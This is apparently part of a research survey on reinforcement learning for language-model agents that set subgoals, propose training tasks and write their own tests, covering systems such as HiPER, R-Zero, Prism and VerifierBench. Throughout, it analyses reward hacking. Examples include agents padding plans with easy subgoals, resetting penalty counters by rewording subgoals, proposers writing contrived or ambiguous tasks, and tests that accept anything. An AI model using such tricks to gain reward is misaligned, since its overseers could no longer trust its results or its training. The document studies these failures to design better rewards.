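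Web agents can learn to plan in a similar way. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) uses two separate models. A planner sees the instruction and the first screenshot and writes the whole list of subgoals, and an actor carries it out. For each task, the planner writes three plans and the actor makes seven attempts at each. The actor's advantage is based on how an attempt compares with others under the same plan, and the planner's is based on how a plan's success rate compares with the average for the three plans. If the actor finishes the task in 5, 2 and 2 of its seven attempts, the average is 3/7, so the first plan has an advantage of +2/7 and the others −1/7. (Mondal and Wang leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) A plan made of easy clicks therefore has a positive advantage only if the actor finishes the task more often with it than it does on average with the other two.

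The trained pair completed 37.2% of the 154 website tasks in the WebArena-Lite-v2 benchmark. The pair completed 35.1% before reinforcement learning and 33.4% when only the actor was trained this way. Mondal and Wang caution that differences of this size could partly reflect variation between runs, so it isn't clear how much the planner's training helped.

A planner trained on the final result may still benefit from setting easier subgoals. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) trains a manager and a worker for TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and crafts a target item. The manager practises proposing subgoals in a simulation that includes the already trained worker. If the worker can reach a subgoal within a set number of steps, the simulation moves to the resulting state. Otherwise the state stays the same and the manager has wasted a turn.

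Suppose this worker usually fails at "make lime stained glass" but can manage "get the glass" and "make the lime dye" separately. The manager will reach the final item more often if it sets the two easier subgoals first, so its training should favour that. An easy subgoal unrelated to the item doesn't bring it any closer. The manager also gains nothing by adding unnecessary subgoals, because the training rule gives each subgoal in a successful run of $l$ subgoals a weight of $1/l$, so the weights always add up to 1. SCOPE crafted the target in 56% of games, compared with 52% for ADaPT, a system that prompts GPT-3.5 to plan and act.

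### When the agent declares its own subgoals finished

Diao and colleagues give their agent more control over its subgoals than HiPER does. The policy sets each subgoal and judges after every action whether it is complete. Once the policy judges a subgoal complete, the system condenses the record of it to a line or two, and the policy writes the next one. Condensing the record keeps the agent's context short, but the policy can close a subgoal at any point.

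The agent earns nothing for closing a subgoal, though. It gets 10 points for finishing the task, and every other term in its reward is a deduction of 0.1 points. It receives a deduction if its output has the wrong format, if a subgoal mentions no object or place that exists in its surroundings, or if it repeats an action and gets the same response for the third time under one subgoal. In attempts that succeed, it also receives a deduction for a subgoal that ended on an error message such as "Nothing happens".

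Diao and colleagues say they penalise only clear mistakes partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. This blocks the padded plan from the previous section, because easy subgoals earn at most zero reward, however many the agent adds.

The penalties could still teach the agent something unintended. The repetition rule counts only repeats under the same subgoal, so a stuck agent could declare the subgoal complete, set a slightly reworded one and restart the count. The rule about error messages wouldn't penalize this in a failed attempt, because it applies only to successful ones. Small penalties matter most in failed attempts, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them when a whole group fails. If 10% of the steps in such a group carry a penalty, those steps have an advantage of −3.

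Diao and colleagues report no such behaviour, but they didn't test for it. Their sensitivity analysis compares success rates across penalty sizes and repetition thresholds, which wouldn't show whether agents were avoiding the rule.

The overall results suggest that any dodging did limited harm. The 3-billion-parameter agent completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks with the penalties and 90.3% with the final reward alone. On ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, the figures were 64.8% and 57.0%. In the paper's examples, wrong judgments of completion look like mistakes rather than shortcuts. In one, a version of the agent without a step for reflecting on its progress had to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. It failed because it moved on to placing the second roll before finding that roll. Moving on early gained it nothing, and it missed the 10 points for finishing.

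### Paying for subgoals that another model sets

Some systems reward a model for reaching subgoals but don't let that model choose them. In *Multi²*, the executor earns 1 for each subgoal it completes in ALFWorld and TextCraft, and 1 for finishing the whole task. A program detects completed subgoals by parsing the record of the episode. The planner, which sets the subgoals, learns only by imitating examples that the researchers extracted with fixed rules from recorded runs of GPT-4-Turbo. The two roles share a base model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights, so training the executor doesn't change the planner and can't make the subgoals easier.

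The same paper also tried training the planner by reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, success on TextCraft fell from 35.6% to 18.0%, and the score on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task fell from 67.6% to 57.6%. The score on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell only slightly, from 57.9% to 56.2%. The paper attributes the declines to reinforcement learning being unstable for breaking tasks down. A planner that had learned to set useless subgoals could cause a similar drop, and success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

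Giving both roles a single set of trainable weights reduced success on TextCraft even more, to 11.1%. *Multi²* attributes this to the roles becoming less specialised. But with shared weights, updates that reward the executor for completing subgoals can also change what the planner writes, which is one way training could encourage easy subgoals.

SCOPE divides the work similarly. Its worker trains on reaching subgoals, but a Python function checks whether it has reached them. A language model wrote that function before training, after seeing 50 example games. MiRA, the training method in the subgoal framework by Wang, Gooding and colleagues, takes its milestones from a separate model. In both cases the subgoals can be badly chosen, but the model rewarded for reaching them can't make them easier.

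### Do completed subgoals predict success?

One sign of trivial subgoals would be that an agent completes them as often when it fails the task as when it succeeds. Mondal and Wang tested for this, following a method from Wang, Gooding and colleagues. They collected the plans and attempts from four runs through their 154 test tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex used the actions and screenshots to judge which subgoals the actor had completed. They then measured how well the fraction of subgoals completed predicted task success.

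The first measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher completed fraction than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the fraction doesn't predict success at all, and 1 means it separates successes from failures perfectly. The AUROC was 0.836 before joint training and 0.838 after it. The second measure, Kendall's rank correlation, measures whether success becomes more common as the completed fraction rises. It was 0.503 before training and 0.516 after. By both measures, the link between completing subgoals and succeeding was about as strong after reinforcement learning as before.

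This is good evidence that the planner didn't replace its plans with pointless ones, but the test would miss some kinds of drift. Suppose every plan has three subgoals, and successful attempts complete all three while failed ones complete only one, giving fractions of 3/3 and 1/3. If the planner adds two subgoals that the actor always completes, the fractions become 5/5 and 3/5. Successful attempts still rank above failed ones, so the AUROC remains perfect even though two fifths of the plan is padding. Counting subgoals per plan before and after training would catch this.

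A high AUROC can also come from the last subgoal alone. For the task "cancel order 302", a plan that ends with cancelling the order will predict success very well, whatever its earlier steps are. Researchers would have to compare attempts with and without those steps to find out whether they help. The choice of judge also adds some uncertainty, because GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the roughly 76,000 example plans the planner first learned from and helped decide whether some of the tasks had succeeded.

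The main limitation of the result is that Mondal and Wang's planner had no incentive to make its subgoals easier, because it earned reward only when the actor finished the task. The test shows that subgoals can remain informative under that rule, but it doesn't show whether they would if completing them earned reward.

### What would happen if completing them paid?

None of these six systems rewards a language model for reaching subgoals that the same training teaches it to choose:

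| System | Who sets the subgoal | Who decides it was reached | Reward that trains the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER (Peng and colleagues) | The trained model | Nobody | Final task, minus penalties for keeping a subgoal and for bad format |
| HIPIF (Diao and colleagues) | The trained model | The trained model | Final task, minus penalties for clear mistakes |
| JHiMA-WebRL (Mondal and Wang) | A trained planner | Nobody during training | Final task |
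| SCOPE (Lu and colleagues) | A trained manager | A program written beforehand | Final task |
| *Multi²* | A planner that imitates examples | A program | None |
| MiRA (Wang, Gooding and colleagues) | A separate model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |

The sensible subgoals in the first four systems aren't evidence against the argument that rewarding agents for reaching their own milestones favours easy ones, because these systems don't give that reward. In HIPIF's case, this is partly because of concern about reward hacking. If anything, the four systems fit the other half of the argument, that agents shouldn't drift towards easy subgoals when their choice of subgoals is trained only on the final result.

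HiPER's published settings can be used to estimate the effect of rewarding an agent for each subgoal it reaches. An ALFWorld episode lasts up to 50 turns, and success is worth 10 points. Suppose the agent also earned 1 point per subgoal, with a program accurately checking every claim. An agent that cooled the cup and put it away in ten turns, completing three subgoals, would earn 13 points. An agent that set "go to the next countertop" as its subgoal on every turn would earn 50. Finishing early would even lower its total, because success ends the episode and with it the chance to earn more subgoal points.

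Cutting the reward for each subgoal to 0.1 would bring the second agent down to 5 points and the first to 10.3, so an agent able to finish the task would score higher by doing so. Before training, however, the smaller HiPER model completed 2.9% of ALFWorld tasks in this output format, so it would average about 0.3 points from final success and could earn up to 5 from walking between countertops. Training would probably make it better at walking between countertops long before it learned to cool a cup.

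This prediction comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, so real training might go differently. A language model already tends to write reasonable subgoals before this training starts, and HiPER penalizes moving far from the original model, which would slow any drift. The prediction is more plausible because Gao and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues found that their models learned to pad mathematical solutions with extra steps when steps earned reward. However, a solution step differs from a subgoal, which the model announces and then pursues over several turns.

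Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources by training two copies of a HiPER-style agent in ALFWorld and rewarding only one of them for completing subgoals. The same program would check completion for both. The researchers would record the number of subgoals per episode, how often the agent reaches them, and how much reaching them raises the chance of success on the same task. If the argument is right, the rewarded copy should set more subgoals and reach them more often, but the effect of reaching them on task success should fall towards zero.

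## What happens when agents write their own training tasks?

Unlike the subgoal-setting agents described above, language models that write whole training tasks (proposers) are rewarded for the tasks they choose. The reward usually depends on how often a solver completes the task. Designers saw early that rewarding completion would encourage easy tasks, so they give the proposer little or nothing for a task that the solver always completes. Proposers trained this way have mostly avoided easy tasks, but several have drifted towards contrived, ambiguous or repetitive ones.

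### From Alice and Bob to R-Zero

The idea comes from *asymmetric self-play*, in which two versions of one agent do different jobs. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues called them Alice and Bob in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). Alice moves around a small simulated world, perhaps switching off a light and opening a door, and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or start from the same place and repeat it. Any task Bob has to repeat is possible because Alice has already done it.

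If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, Alice's reward is

$$R_A=\gamma\,\max(0,\;t_B-t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Bob loses $\gamma t_B$ and so learns to be quick. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the steps that Alice left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps, $\gamma$ is 1 and Alice's task takes 10 steps. Alice earns nothing if Bob also needs 10, and 60 if Bob fails. A task that takes Alice 30 steps earns only 20 if Bob fails. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob can't complete, and needs a new one once Bob has learned it.

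In a test in a 25-position hallway, Alice began with short walks and set longer ones as Bob improved. An Alice that moved at random helped at first but held Bob back later, because Bob never got to practise long walks.

In 2021, OpenAI applied asymmetric self-play to robots that handle objects. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's proposer earned a reward when the solver failed. If a failure is worth 1 and the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's average reward is $1-p$, which is highest for tasks the solver never completes. This reward is risky with a language model, which can write an unanswerable question as easily as an answerable one. Later systems therefore try to give the proposer no reward for tasks the solver always fails, as well as for tasks it always completes.

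*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) trained a single language model both to write short programming exercises, as the proposer, and to solve them, as the solver. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. In one type, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver has to predict the output. In the other types, the solver has to work out a suitable input or the program itself. Python also checks the solver's answer, so the model can't declare a wrong answer right. The proposer earns $1-p$, where $p$ here is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it earns 0 if every attempt fails.

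The formula gives a higher reward the closer $p$ gets to zero without reaching it, although the paper describes it as rewarding moderate difficulty most. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times. Very hard tasks often go unsolved in all eight attempts and earn nothing, so a task with a true success rate of $q$ earns $(1-q)-(1-q)^8$ on average, which is highest when $q$ is about 26%.

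Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python check. They trained two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Nobody supplies the correct answers. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward depends on $\hat p$, the share of the answers that match the label:

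$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

Chen and colleagues use a simpler rule for mathematics. The proposer receives a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 otherwise.

| System | Proposer's reward | Solve rate 0 | Solve rate 0.5 | Solve rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob (Sukhbaatar and colleagues), in the 10-step example | $\gamma\max(0,t_B-t_A)$ | 60 | 30 | 0 |
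| OpenAI's robots | $1-p$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) | $1-p$, but 0 if $p=0$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | $1-2\lvert\hat p-\tfrac12\rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning (Chen and colleagues) | 1 if only some answers agree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every entry in the last column is zero, although Alice can still earn some reward for a task that Bob always completes if he does so slowly. The zeros at the other end of the table are less reliable. In R-Zero, when all ten answers differ, one still matches the label, so $\hat p$ is 0.1 and the Challenger earns 0.2 for a question that may make no sense.

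The all-or-nothing rule can also reward the proposer for fairly easy questions. If the solver gives the same answer 95% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one different answer about a third of the time, and the proposer then earns the full reward. For programming tasks, the proposer in the same system writes five tests and earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. An easy task with one faulty test would earn that reward every time, because a correct program would fail the faulty test and pass the other four.

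### Paying for disagreement

In its first three iterations, R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points, much more than training on questions from an untrained Challenger did. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) cites figures from Huang and colleagues' paper showing that the accuracy of the labels fell from 79% to 63% over the same iterations. By the third iteration, the Solver earned nothing for a correct answer on more than a third of the questions, because their labels were wrong.

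Some of this decline is expected, since the most common answer to a harder question is more often wrong. The reward rule probably makes it worse. A Challenger can split the Solver's answers by asking either a hard question or a vague one. For example, the answer to "How many ways can four people sit at a round table?" is 6 if rotations count as the same arrangement and 24 if they don't. If the Solver gives each answer half the time, the question earns the maximum reward of 1, although no amount of skill would settle which answer is right. R-Zero filters out questions with very high or very low agreement, but an even split passes the filter.

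The Solver's gains didn't last either. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one iteration, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations before declining sharply. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9.

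They also tracked four common warning signs, including how random the model's output was and how varied its wording was. All four fluctuated without showing that anything was wrong. A different measure gave an earlier signal. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then checked how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero, which suggests that the loop was producing little new text. The measure can't show whether wrong labels or repeated questions did more of the damage.

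### Harder theorems that teach less

Formal mathematics avoids wrong labels, which makes other kinds of drift easier to see. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language for writing mathematics whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They measured how many of 3,323 target problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, a 7-billion-parameter model could eventually prove.

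In each round, their proposer, the Conjecturer, looks at every target that is still unsolved and writes a simpler, related theorem for each. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and it trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time. A third copy of the same starting model, the Guide, scores the new theorems. The Conjecturer's reward is the product

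$$R_{\text{synth}}=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

For a theorem with solve rate $s$, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$. It is instead 0 if the Solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the 30% in the batch that the Solver proves most often. A theorem with a solve rate of 0.5 therefore gets 0.5 if it falls outside that top 30%, and theorems with solve rates of 0 or 1 get 0.

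The Guide rates how relevant the theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). These ratings combine into

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives 0. A theorem that scores 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundant premises, gets 6. If the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75 and the product is 4.5. The training system then rescales the products within the batch.

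When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began making theorems hard in a superficial way, by complicating their conclusions. More than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as the average in the targets.

With this reward, a Conjecturer can benefit from using "or" to join false claims to an easy theorem, even though the mathematics gets no harder. Suppose the Solver can always prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, so the Conjecturer gets no reward for posing it. If the Conjecturer uses "or" to add three false claims, the whole statement is still true, but the Solver has to pick out the true claim to prove it. If the Solver picks at random, it succeeds in 25% of attempts and $R_{\text{solve}}$ rises to 0.75.

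Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced far more theorems that were suitable for training, but the Solver proved fewer of the targets. In one example, both versions start from a target about the sides of a triangle. With the Guide, the Conjecturer assumes an order for the side lengths, a natural step towards a proof by cases, while without it, the Conjecturer writes a convoluted statement made up of alternatives. Such statements became common only after about 4 million model outputs, so a shorter experiment could easily have missed them.

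*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes similar drift in two earlier theorem provers. STP's developers added filters to remove inelegant conjectures, and Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

Bailey and colleagues estimated the share of targets each method would eventually solve, called the asymptotic solve rate, by fitting a curve to the share solved so far and taking its limit. This rate was 7% higher for the full method than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model in the same family solved with four attempts per target. The full method also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though it had twice the output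 budget (8 million versus 4 million).

The Guide accounts for only a small part of this. The asymptotic solve rate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a gap of 1.6 points, and these estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data are used to fit the curve. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, so the benefit is probably real but modest. The fall in "or" conclusions is weaker evidence, because the Guide's instructions penalise them.

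Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. When it saw no target and had no Guide, its theorems were difficult but brought no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. A frozen Conjecturer, which saw the targets but received no training, beat ordinary reinforcement learning. But it did worse than the trained Conjecturer without a Guide, even though the trained one was drifting towards contrived theorems. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen Conjecturer wrote and had few useful ones left.

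Self-play doesn't train the Guide, so the Guide doesn't benefit when the Conjecturer is rewarded. The Guide began as a copy of the starting model, which followed the scoring format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues first trained it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini. During a long trial run, they also read the generated theorems, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's prompt to penalise them. People therefore supplied much of the judgment that kept the theorems useful. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will require a Guide that learns during training, and such a Guide would need its own reward.

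These rewards also depend on the Solver being inconsistent. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its attempts at a given theorem became almost identical. Most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, where $R_{\text{solve}}$ is zero, so the Conjecturer had almost nothing to learn from.

### Different wording, same problem

A proposer can also find one kind of question that splits the solver's answers and keep asking it. To prevent this, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its questions' rewards. If a tenth of the batch follows one template, each of those questions loses 0.1. A template question with 50% agreement still earns 0.9, while a fresh question with 70% agreement earns at most 0.6. R-Zero calculates the penalty separately for each batch, so the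 Challenger can reuse the template indefinitely.

The term "diversity illusion", introduced with the R-Diverse system in early 2026, describes training sets in which varied wording hides repeated problems. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) looked for this in R-Zero using an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Mishra sorted about 12,500 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics dataset, into 128 groups, then assigned each generated question to the nearest group. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the groups, and R-Zero's fell into 65. One group held 951 of R-Zero's questions, almost 50 times the average.

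Most questions in that group ask for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another. In the printed examples, the polynomial to be divided is often $x^n+x^{n-1}+\dots+1$, and the divisor changes from $x^2+x+1$ to $x^3+x^2+x+1$ to $x^4+1$. One of these near-copies asks when $x^n+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$, which has no answer because the remainder is always $2$, $x+1$ or $-x$. The same template can therefore produce both repetitive and faulty questions, and a solver guessing at an impossible question may well produce the disagreement that earns a reward.

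Mishra's own system, Prism, gives the proposer a bonus for visiting neglected groups. Its reward is

$$r=g(p)\,\big(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\big).$$

Here $n_c$ is a running count of recent questions in the same group and $\bar n$ is the average count across groups. The factor $g(p)$ is 0 when the Solver's agreement is 0 or 1, 0.375 when it is 0.5, and reaches its maximum of 1 when it is 0.75. At that maximum, a question earns a reward of 6 in an unvisited group, about 2.8 in a group with the average count, and about 1.03 in a group with five times the average. The count carries over from one round to the next, so reusing old templates still earns little reward.

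Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 groups. Prism outscored R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, including by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of school competition problems, and by 3.68 points on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as a rerun under matching conditions, but all seven are identical to the scores Huang and colleagues published, so the comparison may be less controlled than it appears.

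Other results suggest caution about the size of the benefit. On MATH-500, a test set of competition problems, the coverage reward alone added 0.86 points. Also starting each new proposer from the latest Solver brought the total gain to 1.42. Prism scored below R-Zero when the bonus weight was 1 or 8 instead of 5. Mishra measures coverage using the same 128 groups that Prism rewards the proposer for covering. The rise to 107 therefore shows that the proposer responded to its reward, but a separate measure would be more convincing evidence of variety.

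### When one solver is sure of itself

R-Zero treats agreement among a single model's answers as a sign that a question is easy. But a model can also make the same mistake every time. Asked how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, a model might always add 50 and 33 to get 83, which counts the multiples of 6 twice. The correct answer is 67. Because the model's answers all agree, the Challenger gets no reward for a question that exposes a real weakness, and the filter removes the question from the Solver's training.

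Selvendran and Zhang try to catch such cases by using three solvers. Two are the same trained model with different amounts of randomness in its answers, and the third is a Llama model from another family. Each solver's most common answer counts as its vote. The entropy of the votes gives a disagreement score, which is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if only two agree and 1 if all differ. The Challenger's reward is half this score plus an uncertainty term, $\min(\hat p,1-\hat p)$, computed from all 30 answers pooled, minus a penalty for repetition.

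If the first two solvers always answer 83 and the third always answers 67, $\hat p$ is 20/30 and the uncertainty term is 0.33. Adding half of 0.58 gives about 0.62, compared with zero if only the first solver had answered. The split vote shows that the question is worth attention but doesn't settle which answer is right, and a training label chosen by majority would be 83 either way.

With this reward, the average score on three sets of competition mathematics rose by 1.34 points over R-Zero, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by 0.60 points. The new method had one more Challenger iteration than the R-Zero baseline, so extra training may explain some of the gain. The experiment also ran only one iteration with the new reward, too few to show whether rewarding disagreement among solvers prevents the later decline. Questions could also earn a high disagreement score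 because they are vague or too hard for the weakest of the three models.

### Tool-using agents level off early

The systems described so far train models to answer self-contained problems. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that call external tools. A Generator writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct tool call. Programs check that the tool is on the list, that the call includes every required detail, and that those details appear in the request. The Solver then attempts each task eight times.

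The difficulty part of the Generator's reward is 1 if the Solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of attempts. Outside that range it falls off smoothly, to about 0.11 if the Solver always succeeds, but it is 0 if the Solver never does. The 0.11 is a side effect of the smooth slope, which gives the Generator some indication of how far its tasks are from the target range. Replacing the slope with a sharp cut-off lowered the Solver's average score from 47.8% to 44.1%.

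Tool-R0 nearly doubled the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 24.9% to 47.8%. As in the theorem-proving experiments, results were worse when the proposer was frozen, with an average score of 41.7%. When the proposer and solver shared one set of weights, the score was only 30.4%.

Over five iterations, the smaller models generally peaked around the third, then levelled off or declined slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that small models quickly reach the limit of their abilities, so the Generator and Solver settle into a balance. That explanation fits R-Zero, where larger models also lasted longer, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the tasks got worse.

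The sample tasks look sensible. An early request needs one tool with two parameters, while a later one asks for a flight and a hotel with consistent dates, which takes two tools with eleven parameters in total. Real users make requests that are complex in this way. The Generator also earns reward for coherence, and its coherence scores held up as difficulty rose, but the Solver gives those scores, so they aren't an independent check.

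### Which rewards lead to which tasks?

A proposer rewarded for the solver's success would drift towards easy tasks, just as an agent rewarded for reaching its own milestones drifts towards easy ones such as reading the README. None of these systems rewards its proposer this way, and none of their papers reports a trained proposer that settled on tasks the solver always completes. Tasks can still become easy when the solver improves and the tasks don't change, as happened with the frozen Conjecturer. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn of the same effect in tasks stored from early rounds. They also say that proposers return to material the solver has mastered, but the experiment they cite for shrinking gains concerns reused training labels, so it provides little evidence about what proposers choose.

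If the proposer is rewarded when the solver fails, impossible tasks earn the most, unless the proposer has to demonstrate each task as Alice does. Requiring the solver to succeed at least once removes impossible tasks but leaves contrived ones, because adding clutter to a task lowers the solve rate as effectively as adding substance. The "or" theorems are direct evidence of this, and they appeared even though a compiler checked every proof. If the reward depends on whether answers agree rather than whether they are correct, vague and unanswerable questions can earn it too.

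If the reward depends only on the solve rate, an agent can keep writing the same question, because the hundredth copy earns as much as the first if the solver's answers still disagree. Training should eventually teach the solver the template and end the reward, but the disagreement can continue if the question's answer is wrong or missing.

Both corrections that helped used information other than the solve rate. Bailey and colleagues used a list of unsolved targets and a rubric that people had revised, and Mishra used a map of existing mathematics problems. Neither correction measures whether a task improves the solver. Some later reward schemes try to reward that improvement directly.

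## Can agents write reliable tests for their own milestones?

Tests written by agents can be good enough to train on, but only after a program filters out most of them. Unfiltered tests reject good work more often than they accept bad work. A careless filter can reverse this, because a test that accepts everything passes such a filter most easily.

### A test that comes with its own answers

Most of the proposers in the previous section wrote tasks that could be checked with Python, Lean or a vote. Customer service tasks have no such check, so an agent that sets its own must also write the test.

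In the work of Zhou and colleagues, a model writes tasks that have four parts. In one of their environments, a simulated shop, the model starts from a customer's ID and looks up that customer's orders before it writes anything. In the example task in its prompt, the instruction is to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one and pay with a particular card. The checking function reads the shop's database and returns true only if it shows the right item, replacement and card. The example solution is the sequence of calls that makes the exchange, and the examples of failure are near misses, such as the same exchange charged to the wrong card. If a task fails the automatic checks, the model sees the error and can revise the task.

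Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote 800 tasks this way and trained on its own successful attempts at them. Its average success rate on existing test tasks in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. The main comparison was PAE, an earlier method in which the same model proposes tasks without exploring first and then judges its own attempts. PAE reached only 12.9%, and its success rate on airline bookings fell from 2.5% to zero.

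The two methods differ in their instructions as well as their tests, and a second experiment helps to separate the two effects. A larger model demonstrated the tasks, and the small model learned from all the demonstrations, whatever the tests' verdict. The gap between the methods then shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. Better verdicts therefore probably explain much of the original gap, although vague instructions may also do more harm to a model that learns only from its own attempts.

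### How a filter can favour lenient tests

Few of the model's drafts were usable. When Zhou and colleagues required only that the test run as Python code, 47.7% of tasks remained. Also requiring the example solution to pass left 9.5%, and requiring the near misses to fail as well left 5.2%.

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts at tasks from each version and compared the verdicts with what the agent had done. With only the first requirement, many tasks were impossible, such as returning an order that didn't exist. Adding the example solution removed many of these but increased the number of false passes, where the agent earned the reward without doing what the instruction asked. Some tests passed even when the agent did nothing.

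This happened because the filter kept tests that the example solution passed, which favored tests that accept anything. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tests, of which 50 are empty, meaning they accept anything, and 950 check something real. The example solution passes all 50 empty tests but only 15% of the real ones, or about 142, because either the solution or the test often contains a mistake. Filtering therefore raises the share of empty tests from 5% to 26%. For the shop with the double-charging bug, a test that only checks whether the payment page loads would easily get through this filter, since the page also loads after a correct repair.

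Requiring the test to reject the near misses fixes this, because a test that accepts anything fails that requirement. With this third requirement, the researcher found no false passes among the 50 attempts, though a sample that small could still miss a true rate of around 5%. The same model also writes the near misses, so a test can still accept an error that the model didn't think of.

Many false failures remained, mostly because the instructions left out necessary details. For example, one instruction asked the agent to return "one of my latest orders", but only a particular order counted as correct. The method trains only on attempts that pass, so a false failure wastes attempts but does less damage than a false pass, which teaches the agent the wrong behaviour.

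The filter also made the small model's tasks more uniform in difficulty, measured by the length of the example solution, while a 70-billion-parameter model's tasks kept most of their range of difficulty. This may be because a weak model can rarely write a correct solution to a hard task, so few of its hard tasks pass the filter. Training on 800 tasks that people had helped to design and check worked better than training on 800 self-written ones in the one environment where Zhou and colleagues compared them.

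Tests from established benchmarks have similar faults. In the airline environment, 40% of the existing test tasks counted as solved if the agent did nothing, so Zhou and colleagues left those tasks out.

### Stronger models write tests that are too strict

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured test-writing on its own, with much stronger models. Nineteen models received the instructions and environments for 222 agent tasks, and for each task they had to write a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. The tasks involved calling the right tools, changing a database or app, or repairing software.

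The researchers then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden cases. Of these, 1,566 were valid solutions, including many that reached the goal by an unusual route or in a different format. The other 3,427 were invalid, including 798 deliberate attacks, such as a faked sign of success.

Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. Depending on the model, the tests accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. They accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the attacks. Yin and colleagues combine the two main rates into one score:

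$$\text{score}=\text{valid solutions accepted (\%)}+\text{invalid solutions rejected (\%)}-100$$

A test that always gives the same result scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the main comparison, at 62.1, and the weakest model scored 10.6.

If a test always returns a verdict, this score equals the share of good work it accepts minus the share of bad work it accepts. Rad and colleagues' analysis of faulty verifiers, described earlier, implies that training still moves in the right direction as long as that difference is positive. By that standard, even the weakest model's tests would help somewhat on average.

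In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 87.9% and 96.0% of wrongly rejected solutions came from tests that rejected every case for their task. In a separate batch from GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the tests rejected everything. An agent would learn nothing from these tests, because all its attempts would earn zero.

### Why the agents didn't notice

The agents could try out their tests before submitting them. Yin and colleagues read the code and working notes behind 16 faulty tests to find out why this hadn't helped. Each test contained a condition that the task didn't require.

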